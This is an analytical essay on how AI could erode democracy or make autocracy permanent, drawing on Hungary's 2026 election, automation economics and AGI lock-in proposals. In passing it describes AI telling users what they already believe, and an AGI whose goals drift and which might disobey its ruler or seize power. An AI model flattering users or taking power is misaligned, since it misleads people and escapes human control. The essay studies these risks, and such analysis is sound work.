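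Rau and Stokes's figures also give a rough idea of how much democratic erosion is left for other causes to explain. Given one country that is eroding and one that isn't, each in a random year, a model using only the year and each country's polarization assigns the eroding country the higher risk 83 per cent of the time. Adding inequality raises this to 88 per cent. Information could still matter, because polarization may itself be partly a product of the media. It may also be a product of erosion, since leaders who attack courts and journalists tend to divide the country. The model can't separate these possibilities, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect of information is.

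The political scientist Sheri Berman makes a similar case from history in *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026). She points out that the Weimar Republic had one of the most admired constitutions of its time and still collapsed. Scholars who studied its failure after the Second World War concluded that institutions work only in suitable social conditions, such as limited inequality and divisions that cut across one another, so that people who disagree about religion may agree about wages. Berman argues that these overlaps have weakened in the United States as each party has become more uniform and people increasingly mix with others like themselves. Information plays a part in this, because people who rarely meet opposing views have less reason to tolerate them. An AI system that tells users what they already believe could make this worse, but the sorting Berman describes began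 decades before chatbots.

### Rulers who no longer need the public

The economic explanation starts from a different question, which is why people with power would ever share it. One answer is that they needed the people they ruled, and AI may mean that they no longer do. von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews the research behind this argument, which has three premises:

1. Democracy has been rare for most of history.
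2. Industrialization made ordinary people more valuable to those in power, and made democracy less threatening to the rich.
3. Automation may reverse these changes.

If all three are true, democracy may turn out to have depended on an economy that lasted only a few centuries.

**Rarity.** States have existed for about five thousand years, and democracy has been common for less than two hundred. A trend that long can reverse, since the democracies of ancient Greece disappeared after a couple of centuries. But nearly all earlier states governed poor farming societies in which few people could read. If industry explains the rise of democracy, their history shows what happens without industry, and rich countries won't soon return to farming economies. The first premise is a reason not to take democracy for granted, but the argument depends mostly on the third.

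Industrialization created factories that needed trained workers, who could strike. Mass armies needed willing conscripts, and governments needed taxes to pay for wars. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, which suggests that governments gave people the vote in exchange for military service. The rich also had less to lose from democracy. A government can seize a landowner's estate and divide it among farmers, but factory owners can threaten to invest elsewhere, which limits how heavily voters can tax them.

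The evidence for this premise is mixed. Richer countries are more likely to be democracies. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, reports that at the start of this century, over 90 per cent of countries with incomes above $10,000 per person held free and fair elections, compared with fewer than one in five of those below $2,000. But income could reflect many things besides the value of labour. Von Knebel notes that the benefits of mass education took decades to arrive and were widely spread, so it's unclear why any one factory owner would have supported giving up power for it. Countries with heavily armed citizens are no more likely to be democracies, which counts against the simplest version of the theory, that rulers gave people the vote because they feared an armed revolt.

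If machines do most of the work, strikes lose their force. If drones do most of the fighting, a government doesn't need conscripts, and a machine can't refuse to fire on a crowd. Taxes could come mainly from a few AI companies. Inequality might also rise, which would give the owners of those companies more reason to fear voters.

The nearest existing examples are the Gulf oil states, which are rich, can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much, and have remained autocratic. Norway, however, was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Perhaps people need economic leverage to win democracy but can keep it with less. Pensioners in democracies neither work nor fight, yet governments compete for their votes. But governments do so only while they are under pressure to hold elections, and the argument is that automation could remove that pressure.

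### How far automation would have to go

Boix distinguishes partial automation, in which companies still need highly skilled workers, from full automation, in which they need no workers. He expects AI to put less strain on rich democracies than on poor ones, for three reasons. Growth makes the rich mind taxes less. Digital businesses can move abroad more easily than factories, so their owners have less to fear from any one government. Elections push politicians to respond, for example by paying for retraining or slowing the technology down, before people who lose out give up on democracy.

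Each of these reasons could fail. Boix notes that no democracy with an income above $10,000 per person broke down between 1800 and 2007, but by V-Dem's measure Hungary's did in 2018, when its income was well above that level even after allowing for inflation. Data centres and the power plants that supply them can't cross borders as easily as software can. The third reason depends on politicians listening to voters, and Boix worries that they will listen to donors instead. The richest 0.01 per cent of American households gave 10 to 15 per cent of all federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 per cent in 2012.

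Poorer countries have fewer of these protections. Many of them industrialized by offering cheap labour to foreign companies. If robots make labour costs unimportant, the companies may move production back to rich countries to be near their customers. The poorer countries would lose jobs and tax revenue just when they needed to help displaced workers. Boix thinks this would weaken their democracies and make their autocracies less likely to democratize.

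Von Knebel grants that some of the leverage could survive. AI companies still compete for skilled people, and cheap autonomous weapons may spread to groups outside the state, which would give governments a new reason to keep the public content. The second possibility is hardly reassuring, because criminals and insurgents would have access to the same weapons.

The recent decline of democracy also shows little sign of this mechanism. The theory implies that the rich will turn against democracy to avoid redistribution. But the leaders who have eroded democracy recently came to power with the votes of people who felt left behind, and several of them redistributed income. Rau and Stokes note that incomes became more equal under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, and that even Orbán and Narendra Modi favoured more generous spending than rival parties on the right. Today's backsliding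 is therefore not early evidence for the theory, though it doesn't refute the theory's prediction about a future economy.

### Ending democracy without changing anyone's mind

If the economic argument is right, AI could change which regimes are stable without changing what people believe. Suppose a country's economic elite pays 20 units a year in taxes because voters demand public services. Ending elections would save the elite 20 but cost it 30 (10 for extra police and 20 in production lost to strikes), so it tolerates democracy.

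Now suppose machines can do most of the strikers' jobs, so that a general strike costs only 5. Ending elections then costs 15 and saves 20. Nobody has seen any propaganda, every citizen still supports democracy, and everyone knows these figures. Yet democracy is no longer self-enforcing, because its supporters can no longer make ending elections cost more than it saves.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, this amounts to making it harder for society to organise, which moves the boundary between the basins or, if organising becomes hard enough, leaves despotism as the only stable outcome. None of the information effects measured so far comes close to that.

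The example treats the elite as one person with one interest. Company owners would have to trust the new autocrat not to take their companies, and many would prefer to pay the taxes. An elite whose income had doubled might also decide that saving 20 units was not worth the risk. The calculation changes only after machines can replace workers on a very large scale. The economic effect could be much larger than the information effect, but it is a forecast, whereas at least some information effects already exist.

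### Hungary's information advantage

In April 2026, a government with a large information advantage faced a serious challenge and lost. Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail*, by a research institute in Budapest, describes the system Orbán had built as an informational autocracy. His side also used more AI than his opponents did:

- AI-generated images dominated the political imagery on the Facebook pages of government-controlled media, and Fidesz and its allies used AI videos more than any other political actors, as Political Capital (2026) found during the campaign.
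- The National Resistance Movement, a group that supports Fidesz, published deepfakes of Péter Magyar and videos of invented citizens who were furious about his policies. According to The Sun Malaysia's *AI content spreads in Hungary ahead of 2026 elections*, it spent over €1.5 million promoting its posts on Facebook and YouTube, more than any other political organisation in the European Union.
- On TikTok, 34 anonymous accounts posted hundreds of AI videos for Orbán and against Magyar, some of them with talking animals, as Lee and Roache (2026), in *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary's Orbán*, reported for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation.

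Magyar's party, Tisza, won a two-thirds majority (Axios, *Earthquake in Hungary*, 2026). Some people had feared that Orbán would refuse to concede, but he congratulated Magyar early on election night (Michigan Public, *Hungary's Viktor Orbán concedes defeat, ending 16 years in power*, 2026). A lead of more than 18 points would have been hard to dispute, and he might have had more reason to try if the election had been close.

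Observers explain the result in several ways. *Breaking the Spell* attributes it mainly to organising. Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages, and over 2,500 local groups campaigned for Tisza. The party used little AI content itself and made jokes out of some of the government's AI content. Turnout reached a record 79.5 per cent on preliminary figures, as PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) reports. *Breaking the Spell* was written by an activist network, which has reason to favour this explanation, but the rise in turnout of about nine points since 2022 fits it. Magyar was also a former Fidesz insider who concentrated on the cost of living, so he was harder to dismiss than earlier opponents.

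According to Political Capital, Fidesz's propaganda itself failed. The party lost its power to set the agenda, and its pro-Russian message backfired. The study also has a chapter on the party's "campaign of self-disinformation". If Fidesz came to believe its own propaganda, it had the same problem that Farrell and others describe for dictators, even though it was an elected government with polls and opponents.

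The loss of paid advertising may have mattered too. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the European Union in the autumn of 2025, ahead of new transparency rules. For the last six months of the campaign, Fidesz's allies could still make unlimited videos but could no longer pay those platforms to show them to people who weren't looking for them. Reach limits persuasion more than quality does, so a rule about advertising may have done more to protect the election than any rule about deepfakes could have.

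Fidesz still won about 36 per cent of the vote, which Political Capital (2026) takes as a sign that the party's campaign had a significant impact. But those votes could equally have come from loyal supporters who would have voted for the party anyway. Judging the campaign's effect from the vote share requires an estimate of what Fidesz would have won without the campaign.

A comparison with 2022 is more informative. Fidesz controlled much of the media in both elections, but its share of the vote fell by 17 points even though it had far better AI the second time. So control of information wasn't enough to keep Orbán in power once other things had changed, though it may have helped him for years before that. We also can't learn much about chatbots from this election, because the AI content was mainly images and videos, while the large effects in persuasion experiments come from conversations.

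Tisza's two-thirds majority now gives it the same power over the constitution that Orbán used. *Hungary After Orbán* (de Kergolay, 2026) argues that the real test is whether the new government builds a political system that no leader can capture again. Whether it does depends much more on how Tisza uses its majority than on which side makes better videos.

### What a few cases can show

Autocracies have survived other recent challenges. Iran's government survived the protests of January 2026 because its forces were willing to shoot. Automated weapons could make that kind of human cooperation unnecessary. Turkey's government survived the unrest of March 2025, when X agreed to ban opposition accounts. The ban may have weakened the protests, but the government also had other means of control, so they may have failed for other reasons. There is no way to test what would have happened without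 the ban.

These countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the role of information. Orbán had to win an election in which votes were still counted fairly, and he accepted his defeat, while Iran's rulers could ignore public opinion as long as the security forces obeyed. An information advantage helps most when a government needs votes but can limit what voters hear, and Hungary shows that such a government can still lose.

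A single defeat is also weak evidence against the idea that control of the media and better AI help governments win elections. Suppose they raise a government's chance of winning from 60 to 80 per cent, which would be a very large effect. The government would then lose one election in five instead of two in five, so a defeat like Orbán's is only twice as likely if the advantage does nothing as it is if the effect is this large. Someone who considered the two possibilities equally likely before the election should still give the large effect a one in three chance afterwards.

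## Whether an autocracy could become permanent

Orbán could lose power in 2026 because he still had to win elections. Some writers argue that AI could one day allow an autocracy without that weakness to last forever. This is a much stronger claim than saying that AI will help autocracies last longer. If autocracies had a 0.1 per cent chance of democratizing each year, they would last a thousand years on average, but autocracy would not be an absorbing state, because countries would occasionally leave it.

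### The effect on the number of democracies

Suppose that no autocracy ever democratizes and that each democracy has a 1.5 per cent chance of breaking down each year. The share of today's democracies left after t years is then 0.985^t, and half of them are gone after

ln 0.5 / ln 0.985 ≈ 46 years

Each democracy would have a 98.5 per cent chance of surviving any given year, so it would look safe in the short run. But only about 19 of the 87 democracies that existed in 2025 would be left after a century, and eventually none would remain.

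The table applies the two-state formula with the same breakdown rate. It starts with 49 per cent of countries as democracies, the share in 2025.

| Yearly chance that an autocracy democratizes | Average length of an autocratic period | Share of democracies after 50 years | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 40 years | 61% | 62.5% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 34% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 25% | 6% |
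| 0 | Never ends | 23% | 0% |

The last two rows hardly differ for the first 50 years, so nobody living in that period could tell whether autocracy had become permanent or just very durable. After many centuries, there would still be democracies only if autocracy were not permanent.

The 46-year figure depends on an illustrative breakdown rate. At the 2.5 per cent a year that V-Dem's data imply, half of all democracies would have broken down after 27 years. At half that rate, which is roughly what Polity's data imply, it would take 55 years.

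The calculation also assumes that the rate never changes and that every democracy faces the same risk. If half of them instead had a yearly risk of 2.9 per cent and the other half 0.1 per cent, the average would still be 1.5 per cent at the start, but it would now take about 85 years to lose half of all democracies. After 200 years, 41 per cent would be left, compared with 5 per cent if all had the same risk. Democracies might also guard themselves better once they saw that no country ever recovered from a breakdown.

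### Leaders, regimes and autocracy itself

A dictator can fall without the regime ending, and a regime can end without the country becoming a democracy. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) separated these events in *New Data Set* for 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Leaders lasted about seven years on average before being ousted. The median regime lasted 14 years, and the median unbroken period of autocracy lasted 23 or 28 years, depending on the measure of democracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

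Autocracy could therefore be permanent even if every dictator fell, as long as another always took over. Monarchies have come closest to this. By Geddes and colleagues' figures, about 2 per cent of autocratic monarchies fell each year, and only one of the eight countries where this happened, Nepal, became a democracy. Together, these figures imply that about 0.25 per cent of monarchies became democracies each year, or one in 400. Eight cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show that a very durable form of autocracy existed long before AI.

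### How autocracies end

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, examined how autocrats other than monarchs left office between 1992 and 2019 after ruling for at least 20 years. Death in office accounted for 31 per cent of exits, revolts for 24 per cent and coups for 10 per cent. Civil wars removed 13 per cent of those who had concentrated power in their own hands. Coups used to be much more common, removing about half of all autocrats who lost power in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Good Authority's *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*.

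| Way out | What AI would have to do to close it | Could information alone do it? |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | Keep successors loyal to the ruler's aims | Partly, by helping to choose a loyal successor, who may still change course |
| The elite splits or officers stage a coup | Find the plotters or make them unnecessary | Partly, but the people who run the surveillance could join the plot |
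| People rise up | Stop them from organising, or suppress them without soldiers who might refuse | Only if the police can see the uprising coming |
| The regime loses a war | Make the country's forces strong enough to win or deter attack | No |
| The economy fails | Restore growth, or make the regime able to survive without it | Partly, if the ruler acts on better data |
| Insiders accept an election defeat or agree to reform | Win over voters, or stop insiders from giving up power | Possibly, but a ruler who expects to lose may need force to stay |

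Death removes the longest-serving rulers, but their regimes usually survive. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 autocrats who died in office between 1946 and 2012. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that the regime lasted through the following year in 87 per cent of these cases, compared with 43 per cent after other kinds of exit. Part of the difference arises because rulers who died in office had more time to build durable regimes. They had been in power for 16 years on average, against seven for other autocrats, according to Good Authority.

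Geddes and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of autocracies that ended without coercion, through elections or rule changes by insiders, became democracies, compared with fewer than one in five of those that ended through a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion. Autocracy could therefore survive some coups and revolts, but rulers who wanted to prevent democracy would have to stop regime insiders from negotiating a transition.

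A regime's members have less reason to negotiate when power belongs to one person. When an autocracy gives way to democracy, the leader has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding exile, prison and death if the regime was party-based, but only a 36 per cent chance if he or she governed alone. If AI lets a ruler govern without a strong party or army command, it could close the most promising route to democracy by making compromise more dangerous for the ruler, who would have to agree to it.

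Economic failure usually ends a regime indirectly, by leading to something else that brings it down, such as a popular uprising. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, examined more than 1,900 regimes of all kinds since 1789 and found that low income and slow or negative growth predicted breakdown. Low income was strongly related to popular uprisings in particular. Better economic information might prevent some failures, but it can't replace lost oil revenue or end a trade embargo.

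Uprisings show most clearly why information alone is unlikely to make an autocracy permanent. Protest campaigns can bring down regimes, but in most cases only if the military permits it, according to *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath*. Surveillance makes a crowd less likely to gather, but once it has gathered, the outcome depends on whether soldiers obey. Replacing soldiers with machines that never refuse an order would remove that uncertainty. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats a world in which elites no longer need the public for work or war as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome.

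### The case for permanence

In his 2008 book chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan made an early case that totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly every part of their citizens' lives, could become permanent. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he argues that such regimes have ended either through military defeat or because new leaders relaxed control.

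Caplan's extracts on Econlib (2005) describe a "totalitarian dilemma". To last, a regime needs successors who believe in it. But while freer countries exist, it has to expose its future leaders to foreign influences or fall dangerously behind. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are any technology that solves the succession problem and a move towards world government, which would remove the freer rivals.

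The evidence on deaths in office suggests that succession affects an autocracy's harshness more than its survival. Nikita Khrushchev relaxed Stalin's system after Stalin died in 1953, but the Communist Party governed until 1991. A technology that solved the succession problem might have prolonged Soviet terror for decades without much changing the country's chance of becoming a democracy in those years.

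#### Goals that outlive the ruler

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could preserve a set of goals indefinitely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, explains how a dominant power could do this:

1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, for example by building all military and police machines to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making machines that don't.
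3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single loss destroys it.
4. It regularly reloads the original copy to check that later versions still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. A dictator's wishes could serve as the constitution, and the AGI would still enforce them after the dictator died.

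Copying makes an AI system different from a loyal party or a sacred text. Suppose a regime keeps five copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted in a given year, and repairs any damaged copy to match the majority. If the copies fail independently, three or more will fail in the same year only about once in 100,000 years. But adding copies doesn't make shared failures rarer. If all five have the same hidden flaw, and it has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing disaster each year, the system will last about a thousand years on average.

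A ruler might never have to die. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind or training a close imitation of himself, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A regime might also design its future citizens to support it, and then it wouldn't need to watch them. These ideas depend on technologies that don't exist. MacAskill isn't confident that such events will occur, but he thinks events within people's lifetimes are fairly likely to shape the very long-term future.

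#### Escape velocity

A ruler would not need all these technologies at the start. A government could secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether this makes the government permanent depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, its chance of still being in power is 35 per cent after ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and continues to fall towards zero. If the risk of losing power also halves with each period, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, its chance of lasting forever is about 81 per cent.

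Countries tend to become more stable with age. In the pattern that Uhlig and colleagues found for changes in V-Dem's ratings, a country that has been stable for 50 years has roughly an even chance of remaining so for another 50 and, if it does, an even chance of lasting another 100. Every country still changes eventually under that pattern, so for an autocracy to become permanent, AI would have to reduce the risk of change faster than age has so far.

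### Why it might still end

**Rivalry between states.** *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a totalitarian regime would have to take several unlikely steps to become stable. It would first have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. Competitors might defeat it or attract its people before it finished.

This objection is good against a permanent world dictatorship but weaker against an autocracy that only wants to keep its own territory. North Korea has survived for more than 75 years beside a much richer South Korea. MacAskill points out that if technology made defence much easier than attack, rival powers could hold their positions indefinitely. Many separate autocracies could then be permanent, which is all that the calculation about disappearing democracies requires.

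MacAskill expects advanced AI to predict events well enough to prevent many of a ruler's mistakes. But some errors could still go uncorrected, because the ruler's data may be misleading or the ruler may reject accurate advice.

An AGI that enforces fixed goals would have a related problem, because the original copy would know nothing about later inventions or conflicts. Someone would have to explain them before it could judge a new case, and what it learned might change how it interpreted its goals. If the regime prevented it from learning, its judgements would become less suitable as the world changed. MacAskill answers that change will slow once society has made nearly every possible discovery, but a regime would have to survive until then.

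**Conflict among the people in control.** Rulers avoid naming successors because a successor can become a rival. Nursultan Nazarbayev, who ruled Kazakhstan for 29 years, chose Kassym-Jomart Tokayev as president in 2019 and kept much of the power himself. During protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of his remaining post and arrested his allies. People would compete for control of a powerful AI system in a similar way, and the engineers and officials who maintained it would be well placed to take it. Staffing the government with AI copies of the ruler might not solve this. Stalin killed many colleagues whom he suspected of plotting against him, and copies of him would have good reason to suspect one another.

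Every step in the AGI plan assumes that the regime can give an AI the goals it intends and keep those goals from changing. If it can't, the AI might disobey the ruler or take power. That could end the dictatorship, but it would not necessarily give power back to citizens.

The economist Robin Hanson adds, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. A political regime that lasted that long would be permanent for practical purposes.

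These objections make an endless autocracy doubtful, but they are much weaker against one that lasts for centuries. Such a regime would mainly need security forces that don't refuse orders, a way to pass on control, and enough military strength to deter invasion. It would not need perfect copies or a world government.

### Could AI make democracy permanent?

By the same formula, if democracies never broke down and 2.5 per cent of autocracies democratized each year, half of today's autocracies would be democracies in 27 years. The methods for enforcing a dictator's constitution could also, in principle, enforce a democratic one.

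Coups look like the easier route to prevent. If military machines refused unlawful orders, a general couldn't use them to seize the capital. This would protect a democracy better than software that searches for plotters, because it would also work against undetected plots.

Incumbent takeovers are harder to prevent, because elected leaders often use legal powers to carry them out. An AI system that enforced Hungary's constitution would have had to accept the changes Fidesz made with its two-thirds majority or overrule an elected parliament. Letting citizens amend the rules the system enforces also lets a party with a large enough majority change them, but barring amendments takes away part of citizens' ability to govern themselves.

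Machines that obey whoever holds office would make takeovers easier, because human subordinates sometimes refuse orders even at personal risk. The essay *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* warns against taking comfort from the record of stable democracies, since Chile was one until 1973.

#### Proposals

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI gained such an advantage that it became, in effect, a world government. The note, which Forethought describes as closer to work in progress, suggests several safeguards:

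- Several democratic governments should run the project together, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.
- Their agreement should expire after a fixed number of years, when they would have to negotiate a new one.
- Each country should have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain power by rapidly creating new citizens, including digital ones.
- Countries outside the project should receive major benefits and credible assurances that it won't violate their sovereignty.

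The proposal conflicts with Caplan's warning about world government because, as Forethought acknowledges, outsiders would find a joint project harder to restrain than a national one. If one country ran the project, its rivals could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make computer chips until it shared its AI. A coalition might control the whole supply chain and have fewer enemies strong enough to threaten it.

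Nobody has tested these safeguards on anything like AGI. Forethought's precedent for an expiring agreement is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, but its members could not have used satellites to take over the world. Presidential term limits are a closer comparison. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research by Kristin McKie on leaders who reached the end of their final permitted term between 1975 and 2018. About a third tried to get around the limit, and about half of those failed, so the limits held for roughly five in six leaders. But courts, parties, voters and armies could resist those leaders. A deadline would be much harder to enforce against a group that controlled automated forces and had no comparable rival.
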